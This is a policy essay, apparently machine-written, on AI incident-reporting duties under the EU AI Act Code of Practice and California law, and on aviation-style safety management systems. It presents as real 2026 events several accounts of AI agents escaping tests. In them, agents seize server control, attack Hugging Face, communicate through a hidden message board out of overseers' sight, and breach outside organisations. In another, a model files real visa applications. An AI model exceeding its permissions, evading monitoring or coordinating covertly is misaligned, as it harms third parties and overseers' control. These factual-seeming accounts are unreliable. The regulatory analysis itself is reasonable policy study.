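On 5 July, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the same server, where they had already traced suspicious activity to an evaluation. If this was a serious breach involving a model that the Code covers, a report was due by 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. Reporting it might have led someone to ask whether the tests should have resumed. But nobody outside OpenAI had yet suffered any known harm, so the company could have argued that the breach wasn't serious.

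It is less clear whether the Act covers the model. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not excluded, but the Act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory, and this incident was unplanned. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. These exclusions support the lawyers who doubt that the Act applies to models still in testing.

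The Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

The wording gives little support to the reading the Commission wants. An escape doesn't place a model on the market, because nobody has supplied it to anyone. The reading also works for only some duties. A company can report an incident after an escape, but it can't go back and carry out the risk assessment it would have owed beforehand. The Commission's motive is still understandable, since without this reading a provider could cause harm in Europe and owe no report because it had sold nothing.

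A better argument relies on the Commission's guidelines, which treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and count the same provider's later versions as part of the same model. If a research version shares its pre-training run with a model already on sale, the provider arguably owes the same duties for both. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack also supports applying these duties, provided that model was on the EU market by then. Neither argument would apply if a future incident involved only a new, secret model unrelated to anything on sale, which might happen.

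The Commission could have done little about a missing report in July in any case, because its enforcement powers had not yet begun (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

### Where the duties begin

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Virkkunen defended the Act by saying its rules cover the models' lifecycle. The Act does aim to do this, and the Code's risk assessments begin during training. But the Model Report is due when the model goes on the market, and the monitoring is called "post-market". A signatory therefore commits to managing the risks of an unfinished model without having to tell the AI Office much about them.

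Testing also differs from internal use. Suppose the San Francisco company finishes training its next model in March, tests it until May, lets its own engineers write software with it over the summer and starts selling it in October.

| Stage | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, March to May | The Act excludes research and testing before release; the Code still expects risk assessment | Duty to report critical safety incidents; framework covers security of unreleased weights |
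| Use by its own engineers, June to September | Probably covered if the model has systemic risk | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| On sale, from October | All duties | The same, plus a transparency report |

Companies are most likely to misjudge the summer months. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the Act. The exemption for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A company could reply that its engineers' daily work with the model is a form of development, which is often true for an AI company.

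California's incident-reporting duty applies whether or not a model is on sale, but it covers very few events. The EU's duty covers many more events, but it may not apply to models that aren't on sale.

This gap matters because the versions a company runs internally can be more dangerous than the ones customers get. OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to become the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, which would widen the gap between what companies and governments know.

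### Rules and proposals that reach further

SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. New York will require them quarterly. These duties are the best existing answer to the problem because they don't depend on a release or an accident.

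They might not have prevented this incident. A summary for April to June would have reached the state in July at the earliest, and could have included only what its writers knew. The people in charge of OpenAI's response hadn't heard about the message board. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws limit how far a state may share what it learns about internal use, even though the federal government is most likely to need it. A warning about a model's hacking ability could therefore end up in a state office with no power to act on it.

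Federal officials have started to ask for incident reports themselves. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there, in May and August. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and put a defence official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents during training. None of this is a statute with penalties, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and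 what to report.

Periodic reporting would separate disclosure from launch dates by having a company describe its most capable models every few months, released or not. Arnold and Llerena cite the view of METR and similar organisations that this saves time and removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a release. Anthropic's Risk Reports already follow roughly this pattern, though the company chooses which internal models to include. A periodic report could come months after an escape, so companies would still need to give prompt notice of one.

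GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which spent days investigating an attacker it couldn't identify.

A government could go further and require a safety case before a large training run begins. The model couldn't be tested yet, so the safety case would have to rely on containment and monitoring, arguing that the agents can't leave their environment, that staff will notice if they do, and that somebody will stop the run. OpenAI could have written such a document in April 2026 and believed it. Ziosi and colleagues' objection that a safety case can't rule out a danger nobody has thought of is therefore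 especially strong here.

The document could still have been useful if it had listed the events that would invalidate it. One obvious example is an agent reaching the internet without permission, which a team at OpenAI saw in late May. Under a binding safety case, OpenAI would have had to stop training until it had a new safety argument. It later found that forbidden communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, so stopping in May might have changed the model as well as the test.

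### When somebody else runs the test

Models from providers other than OpenAI have also escaped from tests. Help Net Security reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. In October, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. When an outside evaluator misconfigures a test, it is less clear who should be held accountable for the damage.

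Suppose the San Francisco company hires a testing firm in Tallinn and gives it the model with the fewest safeguards, as the Code requires where appropriate. The firm forgets to close an internet connection, and an agent breaks into a Polish logistics company. The testing firm made the mistake, but it does not have to report the incident under the EU's or California's provider rules, because it is neither the model's provider in the EU nor a frontier developer in California. Any duty to report would fall on the San Francisco company.

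Under the Code, the reporting period starts only when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, but the limits on storing and analysing an evaluator's tests may prevent the provider from seeing an escape in progress. A sensible contract with the testing firm would let the provider monitor network traffic solely for safety purposes and require the firm to report any escape the same day.

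The San Francisco company should answer to the authorities, because it chose the testing firm and could have refused to hand over the model until someone had shown that the environment was closed. Otherwise a provider could escape responsibility for its most dangerous tests by outsourcing them. The testing firm should answer to the company under the contract, and to the victim if it was negligent. But if providers push the whole cost onto testing firms, small independent ones will stop taking the work, and the Code depends on them.

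### The case against duties inside the company

There are good reasons to keep incident reports about unreleased models confidential. An unreleased model is among a company's most valuable secrets, and a report on a new training method could be worth a great deal to a competitor. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let METR quote only thirty passages of its agents' raw reasoning. Details of an escape could also help attackers. But these are weak reasons not to write the reports at all, since the regulator needs to know that an agent escaped and what it reached, and seldom how the company trained it.

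The burden of reporting is a real objection if the trigger is too broad. In reward hacking, a model earns its score by a route its testers didn't intend, and OpenAI calls this a common problem found in all current frontier language models. A duty to report every instance would send the AI Office a large number of trivial cases of models looking up answers. A duty that applied only when an agent reached a system outside its test would produce far fewer reports. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations suggest there would still be many, but each would concern something that had already gone wrong.

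The most serious worry is that investigating escapes would discourage testing. OpenAI discovered what its models could do because it tested them with safeguards off. If every escape led to an investigation and perhaps a fine, a company might test with the safeguards on, get a reassuring result and release a model it didn't understand. Besides minimum standards for testing, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit some information as anonymised totals. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly.

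Both ideas would help, provided the protection covers the report and not any carelessness that led to the incident. A company does roughly what the public would want if it tests a dangerous model in a well-built environment and reports an escape it didn't foresee. But a prompt report shouldn't excuse a company that sees its agents on the internet in May and is still running the tests in July.

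## How the duties form a safety management system

A provider can have a safety framework, a risk officer, monitoring and an incident procedure and still fail to act on a warning. In May 2026 a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about it. Airlines try to prevent such failures with a safety management system, a standing arrangement that links a company's safety policy, risk control, checks and learning.

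*A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012) traces these systems to the 1970s, when a British committee argued that companies should manage their own risks instead of merely obeying detailed government rules. Disasters such as the release of dioxins at Seveso in Italy and the Piper Alpha fire in the North Sea then led regulators to require systematic safety management. AI law follows the same approach by having providers write their own frameworks.

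### Four components and a loop

The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, divides a safety management system into four components with twelve elements, and expects companies of any size to have all twelve. Most of these elements have a counterpart in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

| Component | In aviation | In the Code | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy and objectives | Management commitment, accountability, key safety staff, emergency planning, documentation | Safety framework; four roles; records of key decisions | One executive who answers for the whole system; a rehearsed emergency plan |
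| Safety risk management | Finding hazards, assessing and reducing risks | Risk scenarios, evaluations, tiers, safeguards | Little on paper |
| Safety assurance | Measuring safety performance, managing change, improving the system | Trigger-point evaluations, monitoring, incident reports, updates | Targets for the company's own safety performance |
| Safety promotion | Training and communication | Examples of a healthy risk culture | A duty to train staff |

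"Assurance" has a broader meaning in aviation than in the Code. The aviation definition would include a monitoring team at an AI company studying how customers use a model, whereas the Code uses the word for checks used to inform the board about whether risk management is adequate.

Safety promotion has the weakest counterpart among the duties. The Code mentions leaders explaining the framework to staff, but only as one sign of a healthy culture. An engineer who has never read the framework may not realise that an odd result matters. The closest match for emergencies is California's requirement that a large developer's framework cover its response to critical safety incidents.

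The duties form a system when findings from everyday use can change earlier decisions. US rules (eCFR) distinguish a hazard from a risk, which combines the likelihood and severity of the hazard's possible effects. For example, an icy runway is a hazard, and the risk depends on how likely a plane is to slide and how much harm that would cause.

FAA's *Applicability* (2015) requires an airline to apply risk management when it introduces or changes a system, develops an operating procedure, or finds through its checks a new hazard or a safeguard that doesn't work. If pilots report that a warning light is easy to miss, the airline has to reassess the risk and may have to move the light or change the training. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) likewise states that assurance is truly effective only if its findings feed back into risk management.

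### How the Code closes the loop

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, evaluations at trigger points and information about serious incidents feed into a company's risk assessment and safeguards, just as monitoring does.

The trigger-point evaluations don't have to meet the Code's quality standards for full evaluations, so a company can run them often. The San Francisco company might run 20 tasks every four weeks and again whenever it trains the model further or gives it a new tool.

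In a full assessment, the company identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before release and whenever Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report, but it may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

Measure 7.6 gives these examples of grounds for an update:

- one of the conditions that the company had listed in the report has come true;
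- the model's abilities, behaviour or access to tools have changed materially, or will;
- people use the model differently or have built it into different systems;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new evidence suggests that the original tests were materially inaccurate, or much better tests now exist.

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company discovers such grounds | Updated report within "a reasonable amount of time" |
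| The company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update | Full assessment and updated report before the change reaches the market |
| The model is among the company's most capable on the market | Updated report at least every six months |
| The company has confirmed an updated report | Copy to the AI Office within five business days |

Leaving the time for an unplanned update open makes sense because an investigation may take two days or two months. The five-day deadline starts only when an update is confirmed, which requires all the approvals in the company's own procedures, so it adds less pressure than it seems to. A finished draft could wait a month for a committee meeting without starting the deadline, although the company might then struggle to show that the delay was reasonable.

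The six-month update is meant to catch anything the company has overlooked. A company can skip it if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will go on the market within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk. The exemption for unchanged models is the most troubling, because a company that has missed a change will believe it qualifies.

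### One signal, from a customer to the framework

In this invented case, the San Francisco company released its model on 1 March 2027. The company stated in its Model Report that the model couldn't plan a full series of laboratory experiments on its own. In testing, the model had solved 1 of 50 long planning tasks, or 2%. The company added a margin of 10 percentage points, which brought the total to 12%, still below the 20% at which the next tier in its framework begins.

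In May, a software firm in Leuven connects the model to a program that simulates experiments. The model can now test its plans and correct the mistakes. A delighted engineer at the firm mentions this in a message to customer support.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Document | How the signal could be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 4 May | The engineer writes to customer support | Support ticket | Support staff treat the message as praise and close the ticket |
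| Thursday 6 May | Support forwards it to the chief risk officer's monitoring team | Hazard log | Nobody has told support which messages to forward |
| Wednesday 12 May | The team connects the model to the simulator and runs 20 tasks; the model solves 5 | Short test report | The firm won't share its set-up, or the team tests the model without the simulator |
| Thursday 13 May | The chief risk officer finds that the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold; the head of product limits the use of simulators to vetted laboratories | Written finding and decision | The head of product decides to wait for more evidence |
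| 17 May to 11 June | Staff repeat the full assessment with the simulator; the model solves 18 of 60 tasks | Risk assessment | The evaluation team is busy with the next model |
| Friday 18 June | The board's risk committee makes the restriction permanent and approves the updated report | Model Report and changelog | The committee postpones the item |
| Friday 25 June | Last day to give the AI Office the updated report | The same | Nobody at the AI Office reads it closely |
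| Friday 2 July | The company confirms a new trigger point: customers start using a new kind of tool | Framework and changelog | The company deals with this simulator but leaves the framework unchanged |

In the short test on 12 May, the model solves 5 of 20 tasks, or 25%. If its true success rate were still 2%, it would do this well less than once in 10,000 tests, so the rate has clearly risen. But with so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 11% and 47%, so the team can't yet say whether the model has reached the tier. The full assessment gives 30%, or 40% with the margin, which settles that question.

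The head of product acts before that result arrives because Measure 4.2 also applies when it is foreseeable that a risk will soon become unacceptable. A temporary restriction inconveniences some honest customers for five weeks, but waiting would leave the ability open to everyone during that time.

The Code sets no fixed deadline for any step in the forty-five days between the engineer's message and the committee's approval. The deadlines for serious incidents don't apply, because nobody has been hurt and no system has been breached. The San Francisco company would have had to finish the assessment before launch if it had offered the simulator itself, but a customer made the connection, so the company could start only after hearing about it.

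The weakest point is probably the support desk. The engineer isn't complaining, and a form that asks customers to report harm wouldn't prompt anyone to mention a useful new feature. Even an explicit warning can sit in an inbox, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal did for almost 36 hours. A provider could give support staff a short list of subjects they must forward, and ask customers in sensitive fields to report when they connect a new kind of tool.

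If support closes the ticket, the backstop may fail too, because in August the company would see no recorded change in the model's abilities or tools and conclude that it could skip the update due by 1 September. It would be better to claim this exemption only after repeating a short test with the tools customers use most.

FAA's *Notification of hazards to interfacing persons* (2024) also requires an airline that finds a hazard in its operating environment to notify any organisation that contributes to the safety of its products or services and, as far as the airline knows, could address the hazard. For the San Francisco company, these organisations might include the maker of the simulator and the cloud company that hosts the model. The Code only recognises that such cooperation is important.

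### What the general standards add

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, describes a management system for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It requires internal audits, regular reviews by top management and corrective action when the organisation departs from its own rules. An organisation can have an outside body certify that it meets the standard.

These requirements would help with the later steps of the example. Managers could ask in a management review why the framework had no trigger for new tools, and an internal auditor could check whether the new trigger worked. But the standard doesn't set a tier for dangerous biology or specify when a company must withhold a model. A certificate would show that the San Francisco company's management system met the standard, but not that its filter worked.

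The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary and offers no certificate. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to Ziosi and colleagues, an organisation using the framework should specify why it is developing a system, who has a stake in it and which features of the setting will matter. The framework also provides for profiles that adapt the guidance to sectors such as health care. A provider that followed it closely might have asked in February what laboratories were likely to connect to its model.

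Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, mainly address narrow AI systems, which are built for a limited range of tasks. The organisation can describe such a system's purpose and test whether the system fulfils it, whereas the Leuven firm found a use that nobody had described.

Under the Code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards as far as these cover its provisions. A signatory could therefore use its ISO/IEC 42001 audits as part of its assurance, but would still need the Code's tiers, margins and Model Reports.

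European standards are further behind for models than for systems. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC began with the AI Act's high-risk systems, and they drafted their quality-management standard for providers of those systems. There appears to be no harmonised standard for general-purpose models yet, so their providers can't get the presumption of conformity that one would bring.

### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

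Because an airline makes thousands of similar flights, its analysts can set limits for speed or height during a landing approach and have software flag every flight outside them. Conversations with a general-purpose model have no comparable normal range. The model's answer to the Leuven firm might look like any other competent answer, and only a test with and without the simulator reveals the change.

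Airlines also pool what they learn. The National Academies describe a confidential reporting system run by NASA that received more than 106,000 reports in 2023 from pilots, cabin crew, mechanics and others. NASA removes names and publishes the reports in a searchable database. US airlines also share flight data through a programme run by the industry and the FAA. Building the trust and common formats for it took more than 15 years. AI providers can start sooner with simpler data, but competitors are unlikely to share sensitive records just because a database exists.

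The greatest difference from aviation is that nobody certifies a frontier model before its release. An airline buys an aircraft that the regulator has already certified, so much of its own risk management extends an analysis that others have done and checked. A frontier AI provider must also use its management system to make the safety assessment that certification would otherwise provide, with less data and under a regulator that has only recently gained its powers.

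Aviation is a less settled model than the comparison suggests. The National Academies warn that familiar safety data can miss the dangers of new technology. Fuel measurements, for instance, can't be used to assess an electric engine. Software also fails differently from a worn part. It can do exactly what its makers specified and still cause harm, because the specification was wrong or because someone has moved it into a setting it was not meant for. This resembles the Leuven case, where the model had not broken or even changed.

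Measuring safety is difficult in aviation too. ICAO used to have a provision for each country to set an acceptable level of safety performance. *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (ICAO, 2025) replaced it with more basic provisions on managing performance, partly because countries had struggled to set such a level. The new provisions apply from 26 November 2026. This suggests that a regulator will need several attempts to write a usable public limit on AI risk, though it doesn't undermine the case for having one.

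The comparison therefore supports copying aviation's procedures more than it supports assuming that AI providers who copy them will be as safe as airlines. A rule that someone must reassess the risk after a safeguard fails makes sense for any technology. But airlines' low accident rate also depends on certification, long experience and shared data, which a provider doesn't gain by appointing a safety manager.

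### Do these systems reduce accidents?

There is less evidence that safety management systems work than the number of laws requiring them would suggest. Thomas searched seven databases and screened 2,009 articles for a review published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), and only 37 met his criteria. Of these, 23 were about ordinary workplace injuries and 14 were about the rare catastrophes that matter most in aviation and frontier AI.

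The results for workplace injuries are fairly encouraging. Two studies, including one of paint factories, found significantly lower accident rates at companies with certified systems. Neither proves that the systems caused the difference, since careful companies are more likely to seek certification.

For catastrophes, only four studies used objective measures, and their results were mixed. In one, a standard audit of safety management at hazardous plants in Europe did not predict injuries or escapes of dangerous substances. In another, of the UK offshore oil and gas industry, accident rates were lower where management was more committed to safety. A US study found only weak evidence that a company's everyday injury rate predicted catastrophic accidents.

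An AI provider might reduce rude answers, invented facts and user complaints year after year and call this an improvement in safety. But if everyday safety predicts catastrophes as poorly in AI as it did in those US companies, these reductions are weak evidence about the risks from pathogens or loss of control.

Many of the remaining studies are flawed because they asked the same people how good their company's safety management was and how safe the company was. An optimistic manager may rate both highly, so the ratings can agree even if the system achieves nothing. The one randomised trial didn't report whether its intervention reduced accidents.

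Thomas nevertheless concludes that well-implemented systems, especially those that companies put real effort into, are associated with better safety. He found no agreement on which components matter most. This could mean that effort across the whole system matters more than any one component, or that the studies were too weak to separate the components' effects.

### The paperwork objection

In *SMS Under the Microscope*, Darby (2013) reviewed Thomas's report for the Flight Safety Foundation and asked whether the industry had "oversold" safety management systems. Thomas describes these systems as a growing accumulation of common-sense measures. No manager wants to be the one who dropped a measure before an accident, but money and attention are limited, so each addition can take effort away from something more important. The Australian workplace-safety standards also follow the structure of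 the ISO 9000 quality-management standards, and an organisation can satisfy standards of this kind with well-kept files.

Industry lobbyists made the same complaint during the drafting of the Code, arguing that assessing the framework every six months would divert safety engineers to producing redundant documents. The final text set the interval at 12 months.

The usual reply is that some measures, such as parachutes, don't need a randomised trial to justify them. Thomas accepts this for measures such as accident investigation, since a company has to find out what caused an accident to prevent it from happening again. He also argues that a lack of evidence is no excuse for failing to take precautions.

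The reply works for individual measures but not for a whole safety management system, with its twelve elements and manuals. Anyone can see whether a parachute has opened, but a company that has had no catastrophe this year may have a good system or may just have been lucky. The paperwork objection therefore applies to documents that nobody uses. It is much weaker against the hazard log in the example, because without the log the engineer's message would have stayed with the support desk.

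Before legislators respond to an AI incident by requiring another report, they should ask whether somebody had already seen the danger and, if so, why the information went no further.

### Telling a working system from a documented one

Accident counts won't distinguish a good system from a bad one until it is too late, so a regulator has to look at how reports of possible hazards move through the company. Two providers with identical frameworks could each log 200 possible hazards in a year and still differ in how they handle them.

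| Indicator | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time from first report to a decision | 6 days | 70 days |
| Reports that led to a changed safeguard, test or rule | 30 | 1 |
| Dismissed reports with a written reason | 165 of 170 | 20 of 199 |
| Serious weaknesses that outsiders found first | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Agreed repairs still unfinished after the deadline | 3 | 25 |

Provider A is very probably running a working system, and Provider B is mostly keeping records. No single figure would be enough to tell them apart, because a company could improve its total with 30 trivial changes or close reports quickly by dismissing them. The written reasons therefore matter. Careless dismissals would be harder to hide if an inspector read 20 randomly chosen dismissed reports.

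A provider can also test the loop directly. It could plant ten realistic warnings a year at its support desk, in its monitoring alerts and among its engineers, and count how many reach the chief risk officer within a week. If only four arrive, the provider learns that warnings are getting lost before an accident happens. Staff should know that these tests happen, and the provider shouldn't punish people who miss a warning, or they will learn to hide mistakes.

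US airlines must by law have non-punitive reporting, according to the National Academies, while the Code mentions reporting channels and protection from retaliation only as signs of a healthy culture. A witness told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that a safety management system needs a mature safety culture to work. The witness said people in the worst companies care only about getting around the rules, which could be true even of a provider that has every document in the Code.

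Regulators have found it easier to approve documents than to check performance. *Implementation and Administration of the Civil Aviation Safety Authority's Safety Management System*, a 2010–11 audit by the Australian National Audit Office, treated approving airlines' systems and assessing how well they operated as separate tasks. The aviation regulator had no specified date for the assessment. The problem has persisted. The ATSB (2025) announced a study of the systems' limitations after several investigations found significant issues in how airlines implemented and used them.

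The AI Office could avoid this mistake with powers it already has. Under Measure 10.1, a signatory keeps track of its processes and key decisions on systemic risk so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. The AI Office could pick ten customer reports from the past year and ask what happened to each. For the engineer's message of 4 May, the San Francisco company should be able to produce the ticket, the short test, the decision to restrict access and the changed framework. If it can produce only the framework, officials will know to investigate the missing steps.
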